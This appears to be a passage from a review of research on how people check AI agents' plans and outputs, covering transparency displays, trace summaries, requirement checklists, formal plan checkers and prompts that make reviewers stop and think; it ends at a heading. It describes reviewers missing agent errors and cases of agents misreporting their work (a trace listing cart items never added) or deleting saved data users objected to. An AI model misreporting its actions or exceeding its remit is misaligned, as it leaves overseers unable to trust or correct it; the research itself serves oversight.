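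The added information improved accuracy only when it came with a recommendation. People chose correctly 91% of the time with both, and roughly 85% of the time with a recommendation alone. Without a recommendation, the information raised their workload but did not significantly improve their choices. People were slightly worse at identifying inaccurate information when they had a recommendation, doing so correctly 93% of the time, compared with 94% without one. This difference was statistically significant but probably too small to matter in practice.

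### What a confidence label adds

In the confidence experiment, about half the participants also saw a label describing the Recommender as "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They had learned that these meant a 90% and a 60% chance of being right, respectively, and both figures were accurate. Such a label might help people decide when to examine the reasons more closely.

People responded to the labels. When the Recommender was labeled highly confident, they took 10.3 seconds to make a correct choice, compared with 12.0 seconds when it was labeled somewhat confident, and they rated their workload lower (4.2 versus 4.5). They also accepted more of the right advice (91% versus 87%) but rejected less of the wrong advice (64% versus 74%).

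Overall, the labels made no difference to accuracy, time or workload. In every 100 missions, 20 wrong recommendations came with the less confident label, and people accepted about five of them. Another five came with the more confident label, and people accepted about two. People who saw no labels also accepted about seven wrong recommendations. The labels didn't make the fuller display more useful either, although the researchers had expected people to look harder at the reasons when confidence was low.

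One explanation is that the labels alone gave nobody a reason to change a decision. Advice with a 60% chance of being right is better than choosing the other vehicle, so a person who relied only on the labels would accept all of it. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) did find a benefit when they showed a system's changing confidence to pilots dealing with ice during flight. Their system was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high but only 25% of the time when it was low. Pilots could do well by always rejecting the low-confidence advice. Some pilots did this, although it meant also rejecting the quarter that was right.

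Showing the system's confidence may be more useful to people who have other work to do. Tatasciore and colleagues point out that in studies where graded alarms helped, participants were also doing a second task and had less time to check. Their own participants made only one choice at a time and had time to check every recommendation, whatever its label.

### Letting operators choose how much to see

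If people ignore reasons that are always on the screen, they might read them more carefully after asking for them. In the two experiments on choice, participants could request the fullest display for any mission with no time penalty, and they did so on 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second. Twelve of the 73 people in the first experiment and 21 of the 88 in the second never asked for it.

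Participants asked for more information when they found a mission difficult. In the first experiment, they rated mission difficulty at 5.5 out of 10 when they requested more information and 3.9 when they didn't. The stakes had no significant effect on their requests. Participants requested the fullest display on 40% of the missions where a mistake cost more of their bonus and on 37% of the rest. This is a weakness for plan review, where a step that looks easy, such as a payment, may be the most expensive one to get wrong.

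Letting people choose the display did not improve their accuracy. In the first experiment, people accepted 91% of the right advice when they could choose, compared with 92% with the fullest display and 88% with the simplest. Neither their rejection of wrong advice nor their decision times differed significantly between the three. Their NASA-TLX workload was higher when they had to choose, even though that part of the session had half as many missions. The second experiment found no significant difference in workload, perhaps because people saw the simplest display by default and only had to click when they wanted more. Trust was higher when people could choose than with the simplest display.

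The two experiments also did not reproduce some of the group's earlier findings about the fullest display. In the first, people had six seconds to study each mission before the advice appeared, and the two displays appeared in random order, which may have made it harder to develop a routine. In the second, each display had its own block of missions. People who started with the fullest display did no better than people who started with the simplest, but by the third block the fullest display led to faster choices and greater sensitivity, so reading it evidently takes practice.

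Tatasciore and colleagues therefore pooled six of their group's experiments, including these two. On average, the fullest display led people to accept more correct advice, decide faster and report a lower workload. It also made them more willing to agree with the advice, and it did not lead them to reject more of the wrong advice. Individual experiments are noisy, so the pooled result is the best evidence from the series, although it comes from one research group and one task.

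### Why the results differ

Studies disagree about workload partly because they made different comparisons. A researcher who compared the high display with the medium one would conclude that more information reduces workload, while one who compared the medium display with none would conclude that it increases workload. Text also takes longer to read than symbols. Gegoff and colleagues think this may be why their displays saved time when earlier ones, which relied more on text, did not.

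Where the information appears matters too. Skraaning and Jamieson (2021), in *Human Performance Benefits of the Automation Transparency Design Principle*, tested displays with licensed operators in simulated nuclear control rooms. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, the interface in two of their experiments showed what the automation was doing next to the equipment involved, gave details on dedicated displays, and announced the activity aloud. The operators found the task less complex, noticed more faults and responded to them faster.

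In the third experiment, an agent started up the whole plant, and separate displays showed its current step, its past and planned actions, and any alerts. Workload stayed the same, but the operators noticed fewer faults and checked less of the plant's information. They may not have had enough attention for both the plant and the agent, and the new displays may have shifted it away from the plant.

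The kind of information displayed probably explains the RoboLeader results. The symbols above the bars helped because operators could compare them with the map and find specific mistakes. An ambiguous message gives operators more to think about without making mistakes easier to find.

### From one choice to a long plan

The third nuclear experiment is the closest of these studies to reviewing a long plan, and its displays did the most harm. The results for vehicle selection may therefore not apply to long plans, but this is a single study, and its operators had to watch a running plant as well as an agent. The review also includes a study of airline pilots who checked software's proposals for landing at a different airport. The pilots did less checking of their own when the screen showed more of the software's reasons. This saves effort if the reasons are sound, but it would be a problem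 if the software had overlooked something.

A student choosing a vehicle knows what can go wrong, having learned in training that the Recommender may miss a condition or miscalculate its effect. The goal and the weights are always correct, and everything needed to check the advice is on the screen. The student can notice the missing storm symbol only because the map shows the storm. In the Lisbon example, the screen shows that the last session ends at six only if somebody has given the agent the conference programme. The agent could list all its reasons correctly ("cheapest fare on Friday") without revealing the problem.

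Displays that give reasons for each step separately can also fail to show faults between steps. The most detailed vehicle display needs six bars for one choice between two options. A trip plan with six such choices would need 36 bars, and none of them would show that an overnight flight makes the first hotel night unnecessary. To show that, the designer would have to add a forecast for the whole trip, such as where the traveller will be each night.

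Even if people checked each step of a long plan as well as the students checked a vehicle, errors would get through. Suppose an 18-step plan has a 5% chance of an error at each step, and a reviewer catches 65% of the errors, as people did with the fullest display and the more reliable Recommender. If the errors are independent, about 60% of plans contain at least one, and about 27% still do after the review:

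1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.35)¹⁸ ≈ 0.27

The figure could well be higher in practice. The students had been told to expect errors and received feedback after every mission, whereas someone reviewing an agent's plan may never find out what they missed. A reviewer with other agents waiting would also have less time. In earlier work, the Western Australia group found that fuller displays did not offset the effects of time pressure or a second task.

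The reasons a language-model agent gives in text may leave out whatever actually determined its choice. The Recommender's bars, by contrast, showed the calculation behind its advice, so a mistake in the advice was also visible in the bars. An agent's stated confidence may also be wrong, whereas the researchers had matched the labels in the experiment to the true error rates.

The most transferable finding is that a display can do calculations the reviewer would otherwise have to do, as the storm symbol does for the operator. Similarly, printing "lands in Lisbon 07:40 Thursday" beside "hotel from Wednesday" saves working out the arrival date for the traveller, who can check both facts against the bookings.

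## Summaries, citations and requirement checklists

Showing the arrival time beside the hotel dates helps only if someone has already picked those two facts out of everything the agent did. A web agent's trace can contain dozens of actions, and two conflicting facts may be far apart in it. To shorten the search, designers have tried summaries of the trace, links from each claim to its evidence, and checklists of what the user asked for. The most relevant tests of these aids used Magentic-UI, the web agent from Microsoft Research.

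### Magentic-UI and its trace

A plan in Magentic-UI is a list of steps, each with a title, some details and the name of the agent that will carry it out, such as one that browses the web or writes code. The user can edit the list directly or type a request for changes. Mozannar and colleagues chose ordinary language for the steps because program code, though more flexible, would be harder for users to read. On three sets of test tasks, the median plan had two steps and the longest had nine.

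The trace is much longer than the plan. A user who approved "find the latest papers" as one line may have to look through many searches, clicks and scrolls to learn how the agent did it. The trace's text fills the left side of the screen, and the right side shows the live browser or earlier screenshots. When a step is finished, its actions fold under a heading with a summary, and an icon beside an action opens the matching screenshot.

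### Errors that people missed in the full trace

In their first study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had twelve employees of a large technology firm run three tasks at once: put a Hawaiian pizza in an online cart, list the tuna appetizers on a recipe site, and work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Participants could take over the browser and try again, so the results reflect the work of both the person and the agent. Excluding attempts that timed out or hit technical faults, one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe lists and ten of twelve aquarium answers were wrong.

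The aquarium answer is a total of several prices, so one wrong price makes it wrong. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family didn't live in Washington State, whose residents pay different prices. Only two participants noticed, one because the agent asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching. Ticket prices also varied from day to day, and the three participants who saw this each wanted to handle it differently. Ten of the twelve answers were wrong, even though the researchers accepted the agent's default choices unless a participant had asked for something else.

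Another weakness is that a trace is the agent's own account of its work, so checking an answer against it can't expose a mistake that appears in both. In the failed pizza order, the trace listed three items as added to the cart. The participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two.

Mozannar and colleagues appear to report the same sessions, with the same tasks and some of the same remarks, so the two papers are not independent evidence. Participants still gave Magentic-UI 74.6 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire, and nine of the twelve agreed that it was easy to use. They complained of wordy explanations, repetitive screenshots, and plans that packed several ideas into one step. Many edited the plans to add their own preferences. One admitted being "generally quite lenient on the plans" because they had no clear idea of what the system could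 do.

### Three shorter versions of the trace

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wrote three kinds of summary by hand. Twelve employees, eight of whom had taken part before, looked at finished runs and decided whether the agent's answer was correct. They could also reply that there wasn't enough information to tell, and the full trace was always available. For a finished Lisbon booking, the three designs would look roughly like this:

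| Design | What the traveller would see |
|---|---|
| Flowchart | Search flights → sort by price → choose the noon flight home → pay → add to calendar |
| Cited summary | "The agent chose the *cheapest Friday flight*, which *leaves at noon*, and paid for it." Each phrase in italics opens a screenshot |
| Specification | Requirements: ☑ out on Wednesday ☑ back on Friday ☑ cheapest fare. Assumptions: the traveller can leave the conference before noon on Friday |

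The flowchart shows the agent's process, while the specification compares the outcome with the request. Requirements are conditions someone could write down before the run. Assumptions are choices that affect the answer but are hard to foresee, such as whether the buyer of a museum membership wants to bring guests. In the Lisbon example, all three requirements are met and only the assumption reveals the problem, but whoever wrote that assumption had to realise that the conference mattered.

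| | Flowchart | Cited summary | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts, all answers | 57% | 63% | 77% |
| Correct verdicts, wrong answers only | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Correct verdicts, right answers only | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Average time | 391 seconds | 390 seconds | 525 seconds |
| Participants' estimate of doing the task alone | 451 seconds | 460 seconds | 425 seconds |

Participants judged wrong answers correctly most often with the specification, but the evidence is weak. The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct verdicts out of 23, so the best and worst designs differ by six verdicts. Each design also had its own three tasks, which may have differed in difficulty. One of the wrong answers shown with the specification was that no gym near a park in Manhattan had classes before 7 a.m., which some people might doubt with any display. The scoring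 also differed, because "Not enough information" counted as correct for both wrong answers in the cited summaries but for only one of the two in each of the other designs.

Participants took 100 seconds longer to review an answer with the specification than they thought they would need to do the whole task themselves. The comparison is rough because the review times include thinking aloud and the highest estimate participants could choose was "10+" minutes. They probably spent some of the extra time working out how the agent had reached its result. They consulted the full trace eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the cited summary. One participant complained that the specification broke up the context.

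Participants' opinions of the displays didn't match the displays' results very well. On average, they liked the specification most and the full trace least. When eight of them ranked the displays by how well they would support checking, the full trace came first because of its detail, although the first study had shown that people overlook a lot in it.

### How a reasonable process makes a wrong answer look right

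Six of the twelve people explained at least one mistaken approval by saying the agent's process had seemed sensible. One believed the answer because "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical." Another thought they would have followed a similar process themselves.

One task asked for hikes in Yellowstone that had good ratings on a travel site and recommendations from at least three people with children. The agent named two trails, only one of which was on the correct list of four. A flowchart can show the agent searching for hikes and opening the reviews of each one, as a careful person would. But a box labelled "read reviews" looks the same whether or not the agent checked that the reviewers had children. One participant caught an error of this kind by noticing that no step checked whether a reviewer had a child. That person had compared the process with the request instead of asking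 only whether the steps made sense.

How much a reasonable process should count depends on how often wrong answers also come with one:

odds that the answer is right, after seeing the process = odds before × (share of right answers with a reasonable process ÷ share of wrong answers with one)

Suppose half of an agent's answers are right, and 90% of the right answers come with a reasonable process. If only 20% of the wrong answers also come with one, seeing a reasonable process raises the chance that the answer is right from 50% to 82%. If 80% of the wrong answers do, the chance rises only to 53%. People may be used to something like the first case, because a muddled account from a human assistant is often a sign of muddled work. A language model is closer to the second case, because it can write an orderly account of almost anything.

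The presence of evidence had a similar effect. One participant approved a wrong answer because the display had evidence "for all the criteria that I can think of". Others didn't open every screenshot when several supported the same claim. The specification had an advantage because an unticked box could show that the agent had failed to find something. One participant said the other two designs gave an impression of confidence with hardly any reason for it.

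### A checklist linked to the trace

The display in the third study combined the most useful parts of these designs. It listed the requirements beside the full trace and marked each with a green check if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. The assumptions were listed below the requirements. Clicking an icon beside any item scrolled to the relevant text, code or screenshot and highlighted it. A short summary with citations gave the context, but most people ignored it.

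Twelve new participants each judged eight finished runs, four with this display and four with the trace alone. Half the answers in each set were wrong. The design was stronger than the second study's because the researchers balanced the order and swapped the tasks between the two displays. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages and averages.

| | Trace alone | With linked checklist |
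|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time, all answers | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| … when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| … when people missed an error | 252 seconds | 234 seconds |
| Confidence in accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
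| Confidence in catching an error | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Confidence when missing an error | 3.64 | 4.82 |

People caught no more errors with the checklist than without it. Their accuracy rose slightly because they accepted two correct answers that people using the trace alone had rejected. The fuller displays for choosing vehicles showed the same pattern.

The saving in time is also uncertain. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues express the differences as Hedges' g:

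g = (difference between the two averages ÷ typical spread of individual values) × a correction for small samples

The 41 seconds saved on errors that people caught is a medium effect (g = −0.65, 95% CI −1.54 to 0.12). The interval includes zero, so the true effect could be a large saving or none at all. Across all answers, the saving was 12 seconds, with an even wider interval.

The evidence for the rise in confidence is somewhat stronger. For missed errors, g was 0.85, and the interval (0.01 to 1.88) only just excludes zero. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the calculation treats the 22 missed errors as separate cases even though they came from at most twelve people.

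If the effect is real, the checklist removes a useful warning sign, people's lower confidence in the wrong answers they accept. With the trace alone, people were 1.4 points more confident in the right answers they accepted than in the wrong ones, so they could have found more of the errors by rechecking the approvals they were least sure of. With the checklist, they were slightly more confident in the wrong answers, so rechecking their least certain approvals would no longer have turned up more errors than rechecking the others.

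### What a green check mark tells the reviewer

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks contributed to this false confidence. The display based the marks on the agent's own trace, so a requirement the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a check mark. To a reviewer, that mark looks like the result of an independent inspection. A check mark also can't show degrees of certainty. One participant said the system seemed "100% confident" and was unsure whether to trust that.

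Correct check marks can also mislead reviewers when the answer omits something. In one task, an agent had to list the Apple board members who had not held a top executive post at their companies when they joined the board. The agent correctly named Susan Wagner but left out Wanda Austin and Ronald Sugar. A reviewer could follow a link to genuine evidence about Wagner and be satisfied, because no link led to the two missing people. One participant said, "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong". Participants often checked the arithmetic, or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed an error elsewhere.

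Research on AI answers to questions about documents suggests that it matters whether a display gives the reviewer something to check, as a link does, or a verdict, as a check mark does. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared people who had only the document with people who also saw either relevant passages from it or a language model's explanation. Both aids made checking faster without lowering accuracy overall. But people relied on the AI more when they had the explanation, which also recommended a decision, and they missed errors as a result. They relied on it less when they had the passages. For longer answers such as lists and summaries, people were less accurate with either aid than with the document alone, and a trip plan is more like these answers than like a single fact.

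*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes another experiment with a similar result. Explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while citations of sources were associated with less overreliance. But evidence doesn't always help people catch errors. *VArify* (2026), which presents a tool for checking AI answers in food science, cites a study in which even experts on knowledge graphs trusted wrong answers that came with helpful-looking diagrams.

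The third study can't show how much of the false confidence came from the check marks, because the new display added marks, assumptions, highlights, links and a summary all at once. One participant approved an answer because the steps, requirements and assumptions all made sense. A direct test would remove only the marks. None of the three studies seems to have been replicated in published work yet.

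The existing results also come only from people who worked at a large technology firm and had used agents before. Participants could search the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have narrowed the difference between the displays. In the third study, the researchers recorded time and confidence but used no workload questionnaire, so a 12-second reduction in time is the only sign that the checklist reduced effort. Several people found the checklist overwhelming or hard to learn.

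### Who would write the checklist

A person wrote every requirement, assumption and highlight in these studies. In a working product, software would have to write them, and it might overlook the choices that matter most.

*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models find such choices in software projects. One part uses 100 real coding sessions in which a user later objected to something the agent had done, such as deleting saved data during a clean-up. The model is given only what happened before the objection, and must name the decision the user should have checked and point to the evidence for it. Another part makes small changes to a program that alter its meaning but pass all its existing tests, such as counting an answer as correct when it is only similar to the expected one.

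On the real sessions, none of the eight models scored above 0.61 on any of the three measures, which run from 0 to 1. They mostly did better when software first sorted the record into linked groups of requests, actions and responses. The scores don't measure how people would respond to the models' findings. A checklist from a model like these would leave out many of the assumptions that the researchers wrote in by hand, and a reviewer could take a short list to mean that the agent had assumed little. Two participants in the third study, though, became suspicious when they saw few or no assumptions. A separate model's findings could also contradict the agent's account, which the handmade check marks never did.

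### Reviewing a plan while it runs

These summaries and checklists described finished runs, so they linked to evidence that doesn't exist yet when a plan is awaiting approval. The list of requirements could still be useful at that stage, and participants wanted to add and change requirements during planning, but none of these studies tested the list before approval.

Mozannar and colleagues tested feedback on plans using a language model to play the user. On 162 research questions, the agents answered 30% correctly on their own and 52% with a simulated user who had a human-written plan for each question. The simulated user also helped when the agents got stuck and supplied an answer when they gave none, so planning accounts for only part of the gain. The result suggests that a reviewer who knows how to do the task can help a great deal, but the test didn't measure how much effort reviewing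 would take a person or how many faults a person would find.

*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) lets people review a plan in pieces. It is a document editor for scientists that shows an agent's plan as a list of steps. The user can edit any step, assign it to the agent or to themselves, and run the steps all at once or one at a time. After each step, the user can correct the output, for instance by removing irrelevant papers, before the next step uses it. If a change makes the later steps unsuitable, the agent proposes new ones. For the Lisbon trip, a traveller could run only the flight search, see that the cheapest flight home leaves at noon, and change the next step to "cheapest fare after 8 p.m." before the agent pays for anything.

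Sixteen researchers, mostly doctoral students in computer science, each used Cocoa to work on one question from their own projects and an ordinary chat window connected to the same agent to work on another.

| | Cocoa | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Share of session spent reading outputs | 33.6% | 54.1% |
| … planning | 21.5% | 17.4% |
| … correcting outputs or doing steps | 15.2% | 3.1% |
| Easy to steer (median, 1 to 5) | 4 | 3 |
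| Easy to use (median, 1 to 5) | 4 | 4.5 |

Reading took about five minutes less of a 25-minute session with Cocoa than with chat, a large and statistically significant reduction. But reading, planning and correcting together took 70% of the session with Cocoa and 75% with chat. Most of the time saved on reading went into planning and correcting, so the total effort may have changed little. The better rating for steering was statistically significant, but the difference in ease of use was not.

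Feng and colleagues report no NASA-TLX scores and no count of the agent's mistakes that people caught. Participants may have read less because they checked less carefully. They changed 28 of the 86 steps and deleted about two of the 13 items an average step produced, but nobody checked whether they had deleted the right ones. The comparison also can't show which feature helped, because the chat window had no editable plan. The researchers suggest that a version with a plan but without step-by-step running would be a fairer comparison.

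The planning tool for teams of agents, which He and colleagues tested with 13 people, offers similar control. Users can run one step by itself and read a log of what the agent did, such as its search queries or calculations. On scales of 1 to 7, the participants rated their trust in language models at 3.6 and their habit of checking the output at 5.3. People who check less might use the controls differently.

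How much users delegated also changed with time and stakes. In the laboratory, most of Cocoa's users gave every step to the agent, some because they were curious and one because the session was too short to do any themselves. Seven of them then used it for a week on their own research and kept more steps for themselves, including deep reading, running experiments and working out the main idea. One regularly kept the last step because it concerned the new part of the project and "I don't trust the agent" with that. Users who do a step themselves don't have to check the agent's version, but they do have to do the work.

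Running one step at a time also requires the user to be present. Two laboratory participants preferred to let the whole plan run while they read the early results, and to rerun steps if something was wrong. That works when the agent can redo the step, as with a list of papers, but not when it has bought a non-refundable ticket.

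## Automatic plan checks and questions put to the reviewer

An agent following a faulty plan might buy a non-refundable ticket, so it helps to find faults before the agent starts. Software can find some of them by comparing the plan with a set of rules, which leaves the reviewer less to check. Reviewers can also be asked a question about the plan, such as what one of its steps assumes. Answering it adds a little work, but the question is meant to draw their attention to the fault.

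### Checking whether each step can run

*RADAR* (Grover, Sengupta and colleagues, 2020) describes software for a fire chief planning the response to a fire. The chief builds the plan one action at a time, and the software checks it using a formal description of each action's preconditions, which must be true before the action can start, and effects, which are true afterwards. For example, sending an ambulance to a site requires a free ambulance and a connecting road, and afterwards the ambulance is at the site. The software starts from the current situation and goes through the actions in order, applying each action's effects if its preconditions hold and reporting the problem if they don't.

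This procedure could have caught the fault in the credit-card plan. At the payment step, the software would look for the full card number among the facts established so far, find only the last five digits, and report that the step can't run. This check is simple for software, but it works only if somebody has recorded that a payment needs the full number. The procedure would probably miss the surplus step at the end of the television-repair plan, because an unnecessary step can still run.

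RADAR also helps with omissions. Once the chief has chosen a goal, the software lists the "landmarks", actions or situations that every successful plan must include. A "Fix" button adds missing actions but keeps the chief's own actions in their original order, and a "Suggest" button completes an unfinished plan. If no plan can reach the goal, for example because there are too few engines, the software looks for the smallest change that would make one possible.

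The chief can also overrule the software. In one example, RADAR's plan alerts the head of a fire station before sending out rescuers and large engines, and the chief thinks the alert is unnecessary. RADAR shows the chief the two rules behind the alert. The chief accepts the rule about rescuers but rejects the one about engines, and RADAR changes its plan. This is useful when the software's rules are out of date, but it also lets a mistaken chief switch off a correct rule.

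### The study-plan experiment

Grover and colleagues tested several of these aids on a task familiar to students, because fire chiefs are hard to recruit. Using software called iPass, 56 students (50 of them graduate students) each drew up two plans of study for imaginary students. A valid plan needed 30 credits, three courses in the chosen specialization, two research courses, a committee chair from the same field, and a defence in the last semester. Participants had 20 minutes for each plan.

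Four groups of 13 to 15 people took part. The control group had a button that reported only whether the whole plan was valid. A second group also had validation messages that explained why a particular action couldn't go ahead, for example because a course's prerequisite was missing. A third group had suggestions for completing the plan instead of these messages, and the fourth had both.

Students with both aids finished significantly faster than the control group, on the first plan (p < .05) and the second (p < .01). Neither aid made a significant difference on its own. Grover and colleagues take this to mean that both are necessary, but the group with both aids wasn't significantly faster than the groups with one. With so few people in each group, the study could also easily have missed a useful reduction in time from one of the aids.

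Validation may also have taught people the rules. Everyone was quicker on the second plan, but the improvement was largest with both aids, followed by validation alone. Some of this improvement is ordinary practice, and nobody made a further plan without the aids, so it is unclear how much people had learned.

The suggestions created extra work, because students who had them asked for about four per plan and then deleted and added many actions. Grover and colleagues think this happened because the software didn't know the students' preferences. A plan can satisfy every university rule and still contain courses the student doesn't want to take. In their comments, students preferred the validation messages because these pointed to a specific error when they were stuck, although the difference was not significant. They opened the explanations of suggested plans less than once per plan on average.

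The experiment is only a rough guide to reviewing an agent's plan. The students wrote most of the plan themselves, so they already knew what was in it. The researchers had also written all the rules, so the checker covered everything that could make a plan invalid. Students could not submit a plan until it passed, so the experiment measured how long they took to produce a passing plan, not how many faults they overlooked. Many in the control group never produced a valid plan. The experiment included no workload questionnaire, but students who had never filed a plan of study were more likely to call the task simple when they had both aids.

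### From a stated rule to a warning

A university can write its rules in advance, but someone asking an agent for help with a one-off task has to include the rules in the request. VeriPlan, software built by Lee and colleagues, uses a language model (GPT-4) to extract rules from what the user types. It then passes them to a model checker, a program that tests every situation a system can reach against the rules.

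The counsellor who has to escort A, B and C to another room shows how this works. The user's request includes the rule that A and B must not be left alone together. The language model first decides what kind of rule this is. VeriPlan has templates for several kinds, including fixed times, the order of events, conditions, and things that must not happen together. The model then writes the rule in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. In this notation, G means "always", F means "at some point in the future" and U means "until". The rule could be written as:

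G ¬(A and B are in the same room ∧ the counsellor is not in that room)

The symbol ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and", so the formula forbids any moment at which A and B are together without the counsellor. The software translates the formula back into ordinary language. The user ticks a box if it is correct or asks for another attempt, and the software applies only the rules the user has ticked.

Another language-model step translates the plan itself into the checker's language. If the plan takes B first, then A, then C, the checker goes through these situations:

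| What the counsellor has just done | Waiting room | Counselling room | Is the rule broken? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | Counsellor, A, B, C | Nobody | No |
| Taken B across | A, C | Counsellor, B | No |
| Gone back | Counsellor, A, C | B | No |
| Taken A across | C | Counsellor, A, B | No |
| Gone back for C | Counsellor, C | A, B | Yes |

The checker marks the plan invalid and lists the rule as broken. The user sees this warning, and the language model receives it as feedback for a new plan. The software allows three attempts before the user has to change something. Without the checker, a reviewer would have to imagine who was in each room after every move.

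Users can also set how strict each rule is, from 0% to 100%. VeriPlan rejects a plan that breaks a fully strict rule, but a plan that breaks a softer one can still count as valid, with a note about the violation. The softer a rule is, the less likely VeriPlan is to check it. A rule set to 50% may therefore go unchecked in any one attempt, so a plan can break it without a warning appearing. One of the study's twelve participants set the rule against moving anyone without the counsellor to 70%, as a way of negotiating. Four didn't know what effect the percentages had.

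### What people thought of VeriPlan

Each participant worked on two of three tasks: escorting the family, cooking a dinner for guests with different diets, and scheduling a busy week. For each task they tried the full software, a version without the strictness sliders, a version without the rule translator, and the language model alone. They rated each version on seven-point scales. The table gives the p-values for the comparisons in which the full version scored significantly higher.

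| Rating | Without sliders | Without translator | Language model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the output | Not significant | .001 | .001 |
| Usefulness | .047 | .009 | .026 |
| Satisfaction | Not significant | .007 | .010 |
| Ease of use | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |

The p-values suggest that the version without the translator, in which people couldn't correct the checker's rules, was rated slightly lower than the language model alone. The statistical test used the same margin of error for every comparison in the same row, so a smaller p-value implies a lower average rating. Five participants gave up on this version after at most two attempts because the software had misunderstood their rules. One said that every plan would need checking by hand anyway, so it was "probably more efficient for me to just use my brain".

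The full version also had benefits its designers may not have expected. Five people said that seeing their rules listed back to them helped to tidy up a disorganised request. Another got an idea from the software's proposed plans: "I never thought you could bring people back to the waiting room". Ten wanted the software to do more than list broken rules, for example by suggesting which rule to relax. This resembles the result of the study-plan experiment, where combining error messages with suggestions gave the clearest saving.

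These are all opinions. Lee and colleagues did not measure workload, completion time, or how often people accepted a faulty plan. Participants said that the checker saved them time, and eight described checking the language model's plans by hand as a burden. One admitted that they might have accepted the model's answer if they had been paying less attention. Reading and ticking the rules also takes effort, and nobody measured whether it takes less than checking the plan.

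### What a checker cannot catch

A checker can't flag a violation of a rule that nobody stated. The noon flight home from Lisbon meets all of the traveller's stated requirements, so the software can flag it only if somebody adds that the flight must leave after the last session. Even then, a plan step such as "pick the cheapest fare" doesn't include a departure time, so the software has to check the rule after the agent finds a flight, and should do so before the agent pays.

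A wrongly translated rule is harder to notice, because the user believes that the software is enforcing it. Lee and colleagues' table of templates includes a formula for the rule about A, B and C. The formula covers only the waiting room, so a checker using it would accept the obvious plan, which leaves A and B alone in the counselling room. The formula is only an illustration, and the software may have written better ones during the study. A user would also see the formula translated into ordinary language, but a language model writes that translation too. If the translation gave the intended rule instead of what the formula actually means, the user would approve a rule that the checker wasn't applying.

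The language model also translates the plan. If it left out the counsellor's return to the waiting room, the checker would correctly approve a sequence of events that differs from the plan.

How much a checker helps therefore depends partly on what the reviewer does after a plan has passed. If the checker finds a share s of all errors and the reviewer finds a share r of the rest, the share they find together is:

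s + (1 − s) × r

In a hypothetical case, a reviewer working alone finds half of the errors. Adding a checker that finds 60% raises the total to 80% if the reviewer stays equally careful, and to 60% if the reviewer stops looking. But if most errors break unstated rules and the checker finds only 20%, the total falls to 20% when the reviewer stops looking. To still catch half of the errors, the reviewer would have to find at least 37.5% of those the checker missed, and these may well be harder to find.

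Neither study measured whether people review a plan less carefully after it passes an automatic check. Grover and colleagues cite earlier research in which more automation improved routine performance but made people respond worse when the automation failed. The green check marks on web agents' answers are also a concern, because people who saw them were more confident about the errors they missed. A formal checker is more trustworthy than an agent's assessment of its own work, but a reviewer who sees only the word "valid" may not know which rules the software checked. Listing those rules beside the result would at least make that clear.

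### Making the reviewer stop and think

The other aid, the cognitive forcing function, leaves the checking to the reviewer. It is an interface step that makes the reviewer think about a specific question before going on. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists, pausing before a diagnosis, and having to name an alternative diagnosis.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested such steps with AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). According to Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), the steps reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did, but people often found the most effective ones frustrating, complex or cumbersome. The participants judged single recommendations. Ghosh and colleagues wanted to know whether a question about a plan could have the same benefit without the annoyance.

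The researchers recruited 214 people online, who each did five writing tasks. For every task, participants saw a plan and a finished draft based on it. GPT-4o had written both in advance, so everyone saw the same text. Three of the plans had a fault that the researchers had added on purpose, and the matching drafts repeated it.

| Task | Fault in the plan | Result in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Short library notice, as a warm-up | None | – |
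| Report on user reviews of an app | A wrong step, to emphasize the positives | Praise for the app, although many users complained about lost reminders and unreliable syncing |
| Essay in favour of importing prescription drugs | None | – |
| Summary of a council meeting for the mayor | No step for follow-up actions | A closing note of thanks instead of things to do |
| News summary for the managers of the Anne Frank House | Two irrelevant steps | Familiar material about her diary and resilience beside the new findings about her death |

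These faults are subtler than a missing card number. Each plan could run from start to finish, so all three would pass a check of preconditions. The council plan leaves out something the request asks for, and a checker given the request as a list of rules might detect the omission. It is harder to write a formula for whether a report gives enough space to complaints.

After reading the plan and the draft, participants rated how ready they were to use, from 1 to 5. They then went through one of four steps:

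- With the **assumptions prompt**, they chose a step of the plan and answered what it took for granted, either by selecting from two options or by writing their own answer. They had to do this for at least one step.
- With the **what-if prompt**, they picked the most critical step from a list and wrote a few words about what would happen if it failed or changed.
- A third group answered both prompts, starting with assumptions.
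- The control group clicked "Proceed".

Finally, the participants rated the plan and draft again and wrote feedback on them. The researchers used this feedback to judge whether each participant had found the fault or had correctly found nothing wrong.

The fifth step of the app report was "Emphasize commonly cited positives and prioritize general usability improvements". For this step, the assumptions prompt offered two answers. One was that highlighting positives keeps up the team's confidence, which matters most, and the other was that a balanced view is more persuasive. Someone using the what-if prompt would think about this step only if they chose it as the most critical of the six.

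### What the prompts changed

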